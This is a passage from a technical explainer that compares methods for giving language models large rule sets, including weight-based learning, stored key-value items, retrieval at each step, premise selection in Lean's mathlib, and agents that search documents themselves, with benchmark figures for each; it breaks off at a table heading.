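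The outer loop runs only during training. It checks the answer the model gives after the inner loop, then adjusts the *starting* weights so that the next inner loop leads to a better answer. After this training, the model can learn an unfamiliar rule set in a few steps and reason with it. The outer loop also trains the model to recite the facts and rules relevant to the question. Without that task, when distractors were present, the model did no better than one that had learned random facts.

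With all the distractors included, about seven per question, RECKONING scored 82.5%, compared with 70.9% for the model that read everything in its prompt. A model given no facts scored about 64% on these questions, so reading the prompt added only about seven points, while RECKONING added about 19. The advantage was smaller in a model twelve times the size, where RECKONING scored 70.2% on five-hop questions and reading the prompt scored 65%.

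Learning the rules takes time. With four inner steps, RECKONING took 0.97 seconds to answer a single question, while the prompted model took 0.19. RECKONING was faster for 18 questions about the same text, taking 1.5 seconds against the prompted model's 2.0, but the prompted model reprocessed the text for every question, which caching now avoids.

RECKONING's rule sets would all have fitted in a prompt, but its successor, *PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), handles much longer texts. It stores the text in a small set of added weights, leaving the main weights unchanged, and learns from many short segments at once. *PERK* tested a half-billion-parameter model on facts hidden in unrelated documents. On one-hop questions, the model scored 95.3% with 32,000 tokens and 61.4% with 128,000, while GPT-4.1, with the documents in its prompt, scored 87.8% and 69.4%. Learning 128,000 tokens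 took about 21 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. If a rule changes, the system has to learn the text again.

### KBLaM: one key and one value per item

Besides the key that attention compares with a query, each earlier token has a value, a list of numbers that it contributes to the result. The output *y* is a weighted average of these values:

y = Σᵢ exp(wᵢ) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(wᵢ), where wᵢ = q · kᵢ / √D

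Here *q* is the current token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token *i*, and *D* is the number of entries in each vector. The model stores computed keys and values in the KV cache, which is what a provider saves when it caches a prompt.

Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, added entries to this store that did not come from any text in the prompt. Each item of knowledge has a name, a property and a value, such as "Bill", "species" and "ostrich". An embedding model turns "the species of Bill" into one vector and "ostrich" into another. Small trained adapters then convert the first into a key and the second into a value for each attention layer, without any change to the language model's own weights. If item *m* has the score sₘ and the value uₘ, the output becomes:

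y = (Σₘ exp(sₘ) uₘ + Σᵢ exp(wᵢ) vᵢ) / (Σₘ exp(sₘ) + Σᵢ exp(wᵢ))

In KBLaM, the question's tokens attend to every stored item, but the items do not attend to each other, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of items. Ten thousand rules in a prompt take about 200,000 tokens and 20 billion comparisons per layer. Stored as 10,000 items, they need about 500,000 comparisons per layer for a 50-token question. Caching the prompt removes most of that difference, because the question's tokens then need only about 10 million comparisons with the cached ones. KBLaM can also replace one item without changing the others, which a cached prompt does not allow.

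The weakness is that every item takes a share of the attention. Suppose the right item scores 5 points higher than each of the others, which gives it e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other item. Among 100 items, it gets 60% of the attention that goes to items. Among 10,000, it gets 1.5%, and the rest of the average is noise. KBLaM lowers all the items' scores as their number grows, so that they don't take too much attention away from the question, but this doesn't change the right item's share of the attention that goes to items.

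Wang and colleagues reported that KBLaM lost little quality with up to 10,000 items on data like its training data, but did worse on facts from company emails. *AtlasKV* (Huang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) later measured how often KBLaM gave the right item the most attention. On the same email collection, it did so for 51% of questions with 100 items and at most 9% with 10,000. On two more varied collections, it did so for at most 4% with 10,000.

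AtlasKV groups the keys into clusters, and the clusters into larger clusters. With a billion items, the model compares its query with 1,000 top-level keys, then searches only within the best matches, making roughly 200,000 comparisons in total. This lets a billion items fit in less than 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. Finding the right item is harder than fitting them all in memory. With only 10,000 items, AtlasKV ranked the right one first for 16% to 40% of questions, depending on the collection.

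### SR-KI: training the attention to select

KBLaM learns where to attend only through training to give correct answers. In *SR-KI*, Yu, Huang and Liu (2025) trained the attention directly. They found the layer at which supplying the right facts helped most, then penalized the model whenever that layer gave those facts too little attention. When answering, the model keeps only the 100 items with the most attention, so a store of 40,000 facts does not dilute the attention-weighted average.

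With 40,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, the right ones were among the top 100 in 96% of cases. The model also had to cite a label for each fact it used, and cited the right one 69% of the time. This rate fell to 52% when the questions used alternative names for the same people and relations.

Each of SR-KI's questions needed one or two facts that the question identified. The system uses the question to select its 100 items only once, so it has the same difficulty with chains as a single text search. Two of its researchers later built RuleWorld and DynaRule. DynaRule selects again at every step.

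### DynaRule step by step

Yu and colleagues built DynaRule on Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that scored 30% with 1,000 rules in its prompt.

**Encoding the rules.** An embedding model converts each rule into a key vector, which represents the whole rule, and a value vector, which represents only its conclusion. Because the key includes the conclusion, rules that share a condition, such as two different effects of being deeply starving, get different keys.

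**Finding the right layer.** With 100 rules in the store, Yu and colleagues measured how sharply each layer focused on a few of them. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σₘ αₘ ln αₘ

where αₘ is the share of attention that rule *m* receives. Attention spread evenly over 100 rules has an entropy of 4.6. If two rules share all of it equally the entropy is 0.69, and if a single rule has all of it the entropy is zero. Layer 23 had the lowest average, both for English rules and for rules in logical notation. As a check, the researchers supplied the correct rules to one layer at a time and wrong ones to all the others. Accuracy was highest when layer 23 had the correct ones.

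**Training each step.** The training answers are divided into steps, with a special search token before every step after the first. Because a program generated the questions, the needed rules for each step are known. For each needed rule *i*, training reduces this loss:

loss = −ln [exp(aᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/T)]

Here aᵢ is the attention score of rule *i* at layer 23, and the sum covers rule *i* and the candidates that the step does not need. The score comes from the question's tokens in the first step and from the search token in later steps. *T* is 0.05, so a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a rule about seven times the weight. The candidates include the rules needed at other steps, so choosing a rule for step 3 at step 2 counts as a mistake. This teaches the model to pick rules in order.

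The model uses the question to select 100 rules and begins writing its answer. Whenever it produces the search token, layer 23 compares that token's query with all the stored rules again, and the new top 100 replace the old ones.

For example, the question about the medium duck asks how many muddy livers it has after a huge cat believes it. The question leads to the rule that anyone who is believed enters a royal court. The model writes that the duck is in the royal court and produces a search token, which should lead to the rule that anyone there is severely depressed. The next search should find the rule that severe depression brings eternal souls, and the last should find the two rules about muddy livers that give the answer, 16.

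Searching after each conclusion barely helped IRCoT on RuleWorld, but IRCoT used a written sentence as its query and a search engine that had not been trained on such rules. DynaRule is trained to produce a query vector for this search, and the vector can reflect the original question as well as the latest conclusion.

### Accuracy from 100 to 10,000 rules

Yu and colleagues trained KBLaM and SR-KI on the same questions and the same 7B model. In these averages, multi-hop tasks count for half:

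| System | 100 rules | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaRule | 94.8% | 84.8% | 57.0% |
| KBLaM | 91.2% | 68.9% | 0.0% |
| SR-KI | 89.6% | 62.7% | 37.1% |

DynaRule's lead over SR-KI at 10,000 rules is much larger than the 4.3-point margin of error. Its gap with KBLaM at 100 rules is less certain, because nine of the 11 scores printed for KBLaM with English rules are identical to DynaRule's scores with logical notation. This looks like a copying error.

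With 10,000 rules, KBLaM got even single-rule questions wrong. It mixes in the values of all 10,000 rules, and the useful ones were probably lost in the average. Poor ranking can't be the whole explanation, because 37% of the needed rules were still among the 100 that received the most attention.

At 1,000 rules, however, KBLaM did better than SR-KI, mostly because of long chains. KBLaM scored 38% on three-hop questions and 43% on four-hop ones, compared with 18% and 16% for SR-KI. SR-KI discards 900 rules before the first step, and some of them are needed later. The choice between KBLaM and SR-KI therefore involves the same trade-off as the choice between full prompting and retrieval.

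DynaRule found far more of the needed rules than the text searches did. At 10,000 rules, its recall at 100 was 91% for logical notation and 96% for English, compared with 50% and 59% for the hybrid search. On a stricter measure that counts only the top-ranked rules, DynaRule averaged 88% and the hybrid search 22%. The comparison somewhat favors DynaRule, because it searches again at each step while the hybrid search has to find all the rules at once.

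High average recall did not rescue the longer chains:

| Question type | DynaRule, 100 rules | DynaRule, 1,000 | DynaRule, 10,000 | SR-KI, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule | 100% | 99% | 86% | 74% |
| Parallel, 2 to 4 rules | 99% | 99% | 89% | 57% |
| Parallel, 5 to 8 rules | 98% | 97% | 76% | 45% |
| Two hops | 94% | 85% | 56% | 25% |
| Three hops | 95% | 63% | 16% | 14% |
| Four hops | 83% | 67% | 19% | 8% |

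The model can carry out three hops, since it got 95% of these questions right with 100 rules. When the store holds 10,000 rules, the model still works from 100 at a time, so the drop in accuracy must come from which rules it selects. Yu and colleagues found that recall fell at later steps. They suggest that early mistakes carry over, because a wrong conclusion at step 1 produces a wrong query at step 2.

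DynaRule searches at every step to help with questions that chain rules together. With 1,000 rules, this raised three-hop accuracy to 63%, compared with 18% for SR-KI. With 10,000 rules, DynaRule was only slightly more accurate than SR-KI on three-hop questions, and most of its lead came from parallel and two-hop questions.

With 1,000 rules, DynaRule did better than every prompted model, including much larger ones. With the three question types weighted equally, it scored 89% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78%. With 10,000 rules, DynaRule's score under the same weighting was 66%, about the same as the rough estimate of 67% for Claude with every rule in its prompt. A strong model that reads all the rules might therefore do as well as DynaRule, but at a much higher cost per question.

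### Training on the same rules

DynaRule trained on 111,200 questions about the same pool of 100,235 rules that the tests used, though the test questions were new. It doesn't seem to have memorized the answers, because when Yu and colleagues removed the correct rules from a store of 100 rules, accuracy fell sharply, often to zero. But it could have learned which rules tend to follow which, which would help it search.

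They also tested it on rules it had not trained on, and accuracy at 10,000 rules fell only from 57.0% to 50.2%. Most of its skill therefore carries over to new rules of the same kind. But the new rules also came from RuleWorld and used its fixed sentence patterns. A company's refund policy would differ much more from the training rules, and the system may do worse on it, as KBLaM did on company emails.

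The text searches were not trained on RuleWorld, so the 38-point gap between DynaRule and the hybrid search reflects the benefits of both training and searching inside the model. Yu and colleagues did not include an embedding model trained on the same questions and the same labels for each step, which would have separated the two effects. The fairer comparison is with SR-KI, where the gap is 20 points.

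RuleWorld comes with those labels, but for a real policy, people or a stronger model would have to mark which rules each step of each answer needs.

### Open models and compressed rules

These systems all add vectors to a model's attention layers or change its weights. Open models such as Qwen and Llama allow this, but the companies that sell access to Claude, GPT and Gemini don't let customers do it. Someone choosing a system in late 2026 must therefore choose between a small model with DynaRule and a far stronger one that reads the rules as text. The published tests of stored keys and values use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much a frontier model would gain.

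Compressing a rule into one key and one value also loses detail. Wang and colleagues warn that KBLaM may fail to reproduce exact names and numbers, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge the same kind of loss in DynaRule. RuleWorld's rules are about a dozen words long, but a single RuleArena rule can be a whole table of baggage fees, and any price in it could determine the answer.

Exceptions would be a particular problem for DynaRule because its value vector represents only a rule's conclusion. In the rule "a fee accrues interest if it is overdue, unless a written forbearance agreement is in effect", the part about the agreement would go into the key. It could affect whether the model selects the rule, but attention passes on only values, so information about the exception might be lost. RuleWorld can't test this because its rules have no exceptions.

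Its questions also don't test what happens when the store lacks the needed rule. SR-KI's questions did test for missing facts, and as the number of stored facts grew, both SR-KI and KBLaM had trouble declining questions that those facts could not answer. A system that always keeps the top 100 items will do so even if none of them is relevant.

Other designs keep more of the text. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a compressed cache in advance. The extra computation is worthwhile when many requests share the same text. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) saves the uncompressed keys and values of every token, which are identical to those the model would compute if the same text came at the start of a prompt. It handles more than 5,000 facts by loading only some of them for each question. This preserves every detail, but 10,000 rules need about 200,000 entries instead of DynaRule's 10,000, and the system again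 has to choose which rules to load.

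## Choosing lemmas from Lean's mathematical library

Mathlib, the library of the proof assistant Lean, is a real rule set more than thirty times the size of the largest one tested in RuleWorld, which had 10,000 invented rules. A proof assistant is a language for writing theorems and proofs, with a program that checks them. Lean dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). It accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and from theorems it has already checked.

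By mid-2026 mathlib had 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. Even at 20 tokens each, they would take about 6.6 million tokens, far more than a million-token context window can hold.

A theorem works as a rule. For example, the theorem that dividing *n* by itself leaves no remainder applies to every positive whole number *n*. A lemma is a theorem used mainly to prove other theorems. In papers on Lean, a premise is any theorem or definition that a proof uses, and premise selection is choosing which ones to use.

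The number of premises in a proof depends on how one counts. According to the web dashboard *Technical Report*, mathlib had 308,129 theorems, definitions and other items in February 2026, with 8.4 million links between them. That is about 27 links per item. But *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), the paper behind these figures, counts everything that the compiled proof mentions, including items that Lean adds automatically, so a person writing a proof has to think of far fewer premises.

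### SInE: selecting by shared symbols

Irrelevant rules hampered automated provers, which search for proofs mechanically, long before language models existed. *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning* (Hoder and Voronkov, 2011) describes problems based on Open CYC, a collection of more than three million statements of general knowledge. Each problem has a proof that needs fewer than 20 of these statements. Given only those statements, any modern prover would find the proof almost instantly.

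Hoder's filter, SInE, selects statements by their symbols. A symbol triggers a statement if it appears in the statement and no other symbol there is rarer in the rule set. SInE starts with the symbols in the question and selects every statement they trigger. It then does the same with the symbols in those statements, and continues until it finds no new statements.

Here is the birds example again, with the distractor about wounded birds:

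| Statement | How many statements contain each symbol | Triggered by |
|---|---|---|
| A bird that is not abnormal can fly | bird 2, abnormal 2, fly 2 | any of the three |
| Every ostrich is a bird | ostrich 3, bird 2 | bird |
| Every ostrich is abnormal | ostrich 3, abnormal 2 | abnormal |
| Bill is an ostrich | Bill 1, ostrich 3 | Bill |
| Nobody who is wounded can fly | wounded 1, fly 2 | wounded |

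The question "Can Bill fly?" contains "Bill" and "fly", which trigger the fact about Bill and the first rule. That rule contains "bird" and "abnormal", which trigger the two rules about ostriches. SInE therefore selects the four needed statements and leaves out the distractor. A keyword search returned the distractor and missed the rule that ostriches are abnormal.

The method is fragile, though. If we add "Every kite can fly", three statements contain "fly", so "fly" is no longer one of the rarest symbols in the first rule and doesn't trigger that rule. SInE then selects only the fact about Bill. In a similar example from Hoder and Voronkov, adding the statement that pilsner is a beer stops SInE from finding the proof that beer is a liquid.

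They fix this with a tolerance *t*, which lets a symbol trigger a statement if it is at most *t* times as common as the rarest symbol in that statement. With *t* = 1.5, SInE again selects exactly the four needed statements about Bill. But a higher tolerance can let in many distractors. On the CYC problems, with no limit on the number of steps, raising *t* from 1 to 1.2 increased the average selection from about 36,000 statements to 495,000.

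SInE made a large difference on big problems. The Vampire prover solved 243 problems with at least 160,000 atoms (the basic statements that make up a formula). It solved 138 of them only with SInE and one only without it. In the 2009 competition for provers with large rule sets, the four systems that used SInE took the top four places, solving between 35 and 69 of 100 problems. The best system without it solved 18.

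### ReProver: a trained search before every step

*LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a trained search over mathlib. A Lean proof is usually a series of commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which lists what is left to prove.

One of their examples is the theorem that the greatest common divisor of *n* and *n* is *n*. For *n* above zero, the proof first replaces "greatest common divisor" with its definition, Euclid's algorithm, which changes the goal to gcd(*n* mod *n*, *n*) = *n*. The theorem that *n* mod *n* is 0 then reduces the goal to gcd(0, *n*) = *n*, which is another theorem in the library. The original statement doesn't mention remainders, so a search based on it could easily miss the theorem about them, but the remainder is in the proof state after the first tactic.

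Their system, ReProver, therefore searches before every tactic, and its query is the proof state, which Lean computes exactly. IRCoT and DynaRule also search at each step, but their queries depend on a language model's own conclusions, which can be wrong.

ReProver's embedding model is a small transformer called ByT5. Mathlib's own proofs supplied the training labels, since 129,243 of their tactics name at least one premise. Each training step uses eight proof states. Each state comes with one premise that the next tactic used and three others, which makes 32 premises in all. Training reduces this loss:

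loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢⱼ − cos(sᵢ, pⱼ))²

Here sᵢ is the vector of state *i* and pⱼ that of premise *j*. The label lᵢⱼ is 1 if the tactic used the premise and 0 otherwise, so training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and makes those of other pairs unrelated. One of the three extra premises comes from the same file as the correct one. In early experiments with only random extras, the model often picked the wrong theorem from the right file. The same-file premise is a related distractor that trains the model to tell similar theorems apart.

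ReProver also searches only accessible premises, meaning those that come earlier in the same file or in a file it imports. Lean proofs can use only these premises, so the restriction cuts the average number of candidates from 130,262 to 33,160 without excluding any that a proof needs.

Yang and colleagues tested ReProver on 2,000 theorems kept out of training. Selecting these theorems at random makes the test too easy, because mathlib has many near-identical theorems with identical proofs, and a model can copy a proof it saw in training. They therefore made a second split, in which the human proof of every test theorem uses at least one premise that no training proof used.

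| Search method | Recall at 10, random split | Recall at 10, unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| ReProver | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| ReProver searching all premises | 36.2% | 23.1% |
| ReProver trained without same-file distractors | 33.1% | 25.7% |

A second ByT5 model read the proof state and the retrieved premises and suggested 64 tactics at a time. A search program tried the most promising ones for up to ten minutes per theorem. These are the shares of theorems proved:

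| Prover | Random split | Unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy, a mathlib tactic without machine learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Retrieval added only three to four percentage points on each split. One reason may be that the search returned 100 premises, but only 10 to 15 fitted in the second model's input. The prover without retrieval also did better on unseen premises than one might expect. It could sometimes find a proof that didn't need the new premise.

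These scores are out of date. ReProver's model had only 299 million parameters, and the library has grown since. In October 2023, the dataset's version for Lean 4, the current version of the language, had 102,514 theorems, less than half of mathlib's present count.

### LeanHammer: how much better selection could help

A hammer is a tool that fills in small proofs automatically. It selects premises, translates them and the goal into the language of an external prover, and rebuilds any resulting proof in the proof assistant. Zhu, Clune and colleagues built the first general-purpose hammer for Lean (*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, 2025), which selects premises with a trained search called LeanPremise.

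ReProver learned to predict which premises the next tactic uses, while LeanPremise learned to predict which ones the whole proof uses, including those that Lean's automation applied without the author naming them. As a result, LeanPremise had 5.8 million training pairs, with an average of 12.45 correct premises per proof state.

The table compares sources of premises for the same hammer on theorems from mathlib. MePo is an older filter that, like SInE, selects premises by the symbols they share with the theorem and gives less weight to common symbols.

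| Source of premises | Recall at 32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| ReProver's search | 38.7% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise | 72.7% | 33.3% |
| The human proof | all supplied | 43.0% |

Even with the premises of the human proof, the hammer failed to prove 57% of the theorems, so perfect selection would add only about ten points to LeanPremise's score. Zhu and colleagues found that some of these failures came from problems the translation couldn't handle or proofs that needed induction or arithmetic. A better prover can raise this limit. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026) supplied the premises of the original proofs to several tools, which together proved 124,854 of 196,083 mathlib theorems, or 64%.

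LeanPremise and MePo together proved 37.6%, so matching symbols still finds some premises that a trained model misses.

Irrelevant premises can hurt both hammers and language models. The table's results come from trying four settings of the hammer on each theorem. In the default setting alone, ReProver's premises lowered the share of theorems proved from 16.9% to 12.0%. Zhu and colleagues argue that a hammer tolerates irrelevant premises much better than missing ones, but their hammer worked best with only 16 premises for the external prover and 32 for another part of the system.

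LeanPremise also worked on six Lean projects outside mathlib, although it was trained only on mathlib. In the default setting, the hammer proved an average of 14.9% of their theorems without premises, 20.7% with LeanPremise and 26.1% with the premises of the human proofs. LeanPremise therefore closed about half of the gap between no premises and human premises, much as it did on mathlib. This is stronger evidence that a trained search can work on an unfamiliar rule set than DynaRule's test on new rules, because those rules also came from RuleWorld.

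### How the provers of 2026 find lemmas

The strongest provers now use general language models that can search at any point during a proof. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), the model edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. It has three search tools. LeanExplore combines keywords and embeddings, Loogle finds statements of a given form, and grep finds exact text. When an attempt fails, the model writes a summary for the next one that includes the names of useful lemmas. With GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved 90 of 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral exams.

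Other systems give the model similar tools. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) adds a search tool called LeanDex to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) trains its own model to use an embedding search of mathlib, with up to 28 tool calls per attempt.

These models also remember much of mathlib from training, but their memory can be out of date. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) found that 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's came from bad imports, often from older versions of Lean or mathlib, compared with 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. These errors occurred even though the prompt stated the correct version and the models had search tools.

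Requena and colleagues also added parts to their prover one at a time, testing it with Opus 4.5 on 100 Putnam problems. Lean's error messages improved the results most, followed by notes on earlier attempts. Search tools also helped, but less than the other two.

Search helped more in *LeanCat* (2025), which tests category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro proved 7.5% of the medium problems without search and 17.5% with it. It proved none of the hard problems without search and at least one with it. The most likely reason search helped more is that competition problems mostly rely on well-known theorems, which a model can remember, while category theory in Lean depends on more specialized parts of the library. The two experiments also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

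*LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares search systems using the same prover, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had eight rounds to prove each of 100 graduate-level algebra problems. It solved 4 without retrieval, between 7 and 16 with other search systems, and 20 with the paper's own system. That system also uses language models to plan the proof, so some of the improvement may come from the planning.

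One of their examples shows why planning helps. The problem is to prove that (*x*ᵖ − 1)/(*x* − 1) cannot be factored into simpler polynomials with whole-number coefficients when *p* is prime. Mathlib already has this result, but it is about "cyclotomic polynomials", a term that the problem doesn't contain. A short proof needs three lemmas from distant parts of the library, and searching for them requires first recognizing the expression as a cyclotomic polynomial.

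The system works in a loop:

1. A language model outlines a proof and writes a search query in English for each step.
2. An embedding search compares each query with English descriptions of mathlib's contents.
3. Another model removes irrelevant results, even if this leaves none for a step.
4. A third check decides whether the library supports the outline. If it doesn't, the model revises the outline, up to three times.

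The embedding model is Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Yu and colleagues also used for RuleWorld. When a second model reordered its results, the right item was in the top ten for 78% of queries describing a particular item in mathlib. Finding the lemmas for a whole proof was harder. On 69 theorems, each needing about three lemmas or groups of interchangeable lemmas, the full system had a recall at 10 of 46.1%. For only 30.4% of the theorems did it find every lemma needed for at least one complete proof. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be knowing what to search for.

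On the same test, ReProver and LeanPremise had a recall at 10 of about 5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this mostly to the two systems' different purpose, which is to find premises that help with the current proof state.

### What other rule sets lack

Each full name in Lean refers to a single definition, so disputes over wording like those in RuleWorld can't arise. Mathlib's proofs also record which theorems they use, which provides millions of training examples without anyone labelling them.

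Failing to find a theorem is also less harmful in Lean than missing the exception was in the birds example. Lean makes no closed-world assumption, so a failed search may prevent a proof, but it can never make a new statement provable or make Lean accept a wrong proof.

Because Lean immediately checks each submission and reports any errors, a prover can recover from a failed search by trying again. This let Moalla and colleagues keep h1 running through one successful attempt in which it summarized its progress and started a new round 1,123 times. No comparable program can check whether a model has overlooked a clause in a baggage policy.

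A prover that fails to find a lemma can also prove it again, because theorems follow from more basic statements. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, gives agents a search tool and instructions to build any theory that mathlib lacks. A model that misses an airline's surcharge rule cannot work it out, because the surcharge does not follow from anything else.

However, Lean checks only the proof, not whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Moalla and colleagues found that h1 could disprove a published Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, because its translator had left out a condition. Translating a policy into Lean would carry the same risk. If the translator forgot an exception, Lean would accept proofs of wrong conclusions.

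## Recursive Language Models and τ-Knowledge: models that search for themselves

The provers that search mathlib decide what to look up and when. Language models now work through policies, program code and ordinary documents in the same way, usually without a checker like Lean to report a gap. A model that chooses an action, such as a search, reads the result and then chooses again is called an agent. It reads only what it looks up, so the rule set doesn't have to fit in the context window.

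Alternating search with deduction dates back to the systems built for EntailmentBank. Two versions of this method, both using a 7B model and a fixed search engine, did not improve results on RuleWorld's invented rules. Newer agents use far stronger models, can search any number of times, and in some cases write their own search programs.

### Keeping the input in a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the whole input outside the model. Their system, the RLM, stores it as a variable (a named piece of data) in a Python programming session. The model receives the question, the length of the input and instructions for reading it. It then works in a loop:

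1. The model writes code, for example to search the variable for a word or print part of it.
2. The session runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever it prints.
3. The model reads this and writes more code, until it gives a final answer.

The code can also make recursive calls, which run a language model on any piece of the input. Since a call is a line of code, a short program can repeat it for every page of the input and store the answers in another variable. For example, a program could split 10,000 of RuleWorld's rules into 100 groups of 100 and ask a model which rules in each group might apply to a big fox in a celestial garden.

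Shortening the printed text keeps the main model's prompt small. If each turn adds 5,000 tokens, GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens fits about 54 turns, and each turn can start any number of calls. In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls.

### One run over 1,000 documents

The answer to one test question is the name of a beauty pageant winner. The pageant was part of a town festival in its thirteenth anniversary year, and the festival is named after a vegetable stew that contains fish and a salty condiment. The input was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times GPT-5's context window.

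1. GPT-5 wrote a program that searched all the documents for a list of words and printed the text around each match. Some of the words, such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", came from the question. Others came from the model's own knowledge, including "dinengdeng" (a Filipino stew) and "La Union" (a province in the Philippines).
2. One match looked promising, so GPT-5 passed that text to GPT-5-mini, which named Maria Dalmacio as the likely winner.
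3. GPT-5 made two more calls to check the year, the anniversary and the name. It then gave the name as its answer, which was correct.

The run cost 7.9 cents. Having GPT-5-mini read all 8.3 million tokens would have cost about $2 at the price Zhang and colleagues use. GPT-5 needed to read so little partly because it guessed what the stew was. Such guesses would not help with RuleWorld's rules, because they are arbitrary.

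### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues used four sets of tasks:

- **BrowseComp-Plus:** 150 questions like the one about the pageant, each with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents.
- **CodeQA:** multiple-choice questions about software projects of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
- **OOLONG:** 50 questions about a list of thousands of short trivia questions, such as whether more of them ask for a number than for a description. The list has 131,000 tokens, and nearly every line affects the answer.
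- **OOLONG-Pairs:** 20 questions that ask for every pair of users who meet some condition, from a list of 32,000 tokens.

These are the results with GPT-5, with the average cost per question in brackets. The scores for OOLONG-Pairs are F1 scores.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompting | 0% (did not fit) | 24% ($0.13) | 44% ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
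| Summarizing whenever the window fills up | 70.5% ($0.57) | 58% ($1.31) | 46% ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| RLM without recursive calls | 88% ($0.44) | 58% ($0.18) | 36% ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM with recursive calls | 91.3% ($0.99) | 62% ($0.11) | 56% ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On BrowseComp-Plus, an agent that searched the documents with BM25 scored 51%, at an average cost of $0.71.

Full prompting failed on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit, so that result doesn't measure how well GPT-5 reads. On OOLONG, where the input did fit, the RLM answered 28 of 50 questions correctly and full prompting answered 22, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap on OOLONG-Pairs is much too large to be chance, but it may come as much from writing the answer as from reading the input. In one run, 131 users met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs. A program can list them instantly,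 but a model answering directly has to write out each one.

The cost of an RLM run is hard to predict. The median run was cheaper than full prompting, but a few very long runs raised the average.

Ordinary coding agents found information about as well. OpenCode, an open-source agent, scored 94% on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5 when the documents were in a file and 0% when they were in its prompt. So for questions that depend on a few documents among many, the gain comes from keeping the text out of the prompt, which doesn't require recursive calls.

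### What the recursive calls add

Removing the recursive calls made little difference on BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA. With Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, the RLM scored higher on CodeQA without them (66%, compared with 56%). But on OOLONG, removing them lowered GPT-5's score from 56% to 36%. A program can find every line that contains a word, but OOLONG requires classifying questions such as "What is a tonne?" by the kind of answer they need, which takes a language model.

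Applying a rule set involves both text search and judgements about meaning. A program can find every rule that mentions "ostrich", but deciding whether a clause about "any sum outstanding" covers a customer's late fee depends on what the clause means. A large policy may need thousands of such judgements.

Weaker models handled the freedom badly. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made a separate call for every line of the input, so Zhang and colleagues warned against this in its instructions. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, it had stored a complete answer in a variable by the end of its first step. It then recomputed the answer several times, ignored the stored version and wrote out a wrong one, at a cost of $1.12. *DAR* reports a similar split, in which putting the rules in a file helped GPT-5.2 but hurt a small Qwen model.

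Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on one another, much like the steps in a chain of rules. The model scored 38.7% by itself, 50.6% as an RLM, and 65.6% as an RLM with instructions for splitting up the problem. The instructions were to list the parts and their dependencies, solve each part once its inputs were ready, and check every answer before using it in another part. Without these instructions, the RLM scored only 5.6% on the mathematics problems, compared with 26.0% for the model by itself. Similar instructions lowered the overall score of the model by itself to 28.6%, so they helped only when the model had a way to carry them out.

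### τ-Knowledge: a bank's policies in 698 documents

None of these tasks requires a model to apply a policy. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a customer service agent at an invented bank. The bank's policies, product descriptions and internal procedures fill 698 documents and total about 195,000 tokens, about a fifth of a million-token window. The 97 tasks each need an average of 18.6 documents, less than 3% of the total.

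The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and changes the bank's records by calling software tools. It can learn about 51 of these tools only from the documents, so if it misses the right document, it cannot take the action that needs the tool. A task counts as solved only if the final records are exactly right. Solving one takes 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33.

In one task, a customer wants to do four things in this order: close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account. Following that order would make both new accounts impossible because of two policies in separate documents. One refuses a business account to anyone who has a closed account. The other requires a customer to have held an account for at least 14 days before opening savings, and closing the checking account would leave this customer with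 only a 12-day-old account. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts before it closes anything.

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of searching. In three of them, the agent writes queries for BM25 or one of two embedding models and gets ten documents each time. In the fourth, the documents are files, and the agent explores them with ordinary terminal commands that search for exact text or print a file. There was no limit on the number of searches. In two further conditions, the prompt contained either the whole collection or only the needed documents. These are the shares of tasks solved on a single attempt:

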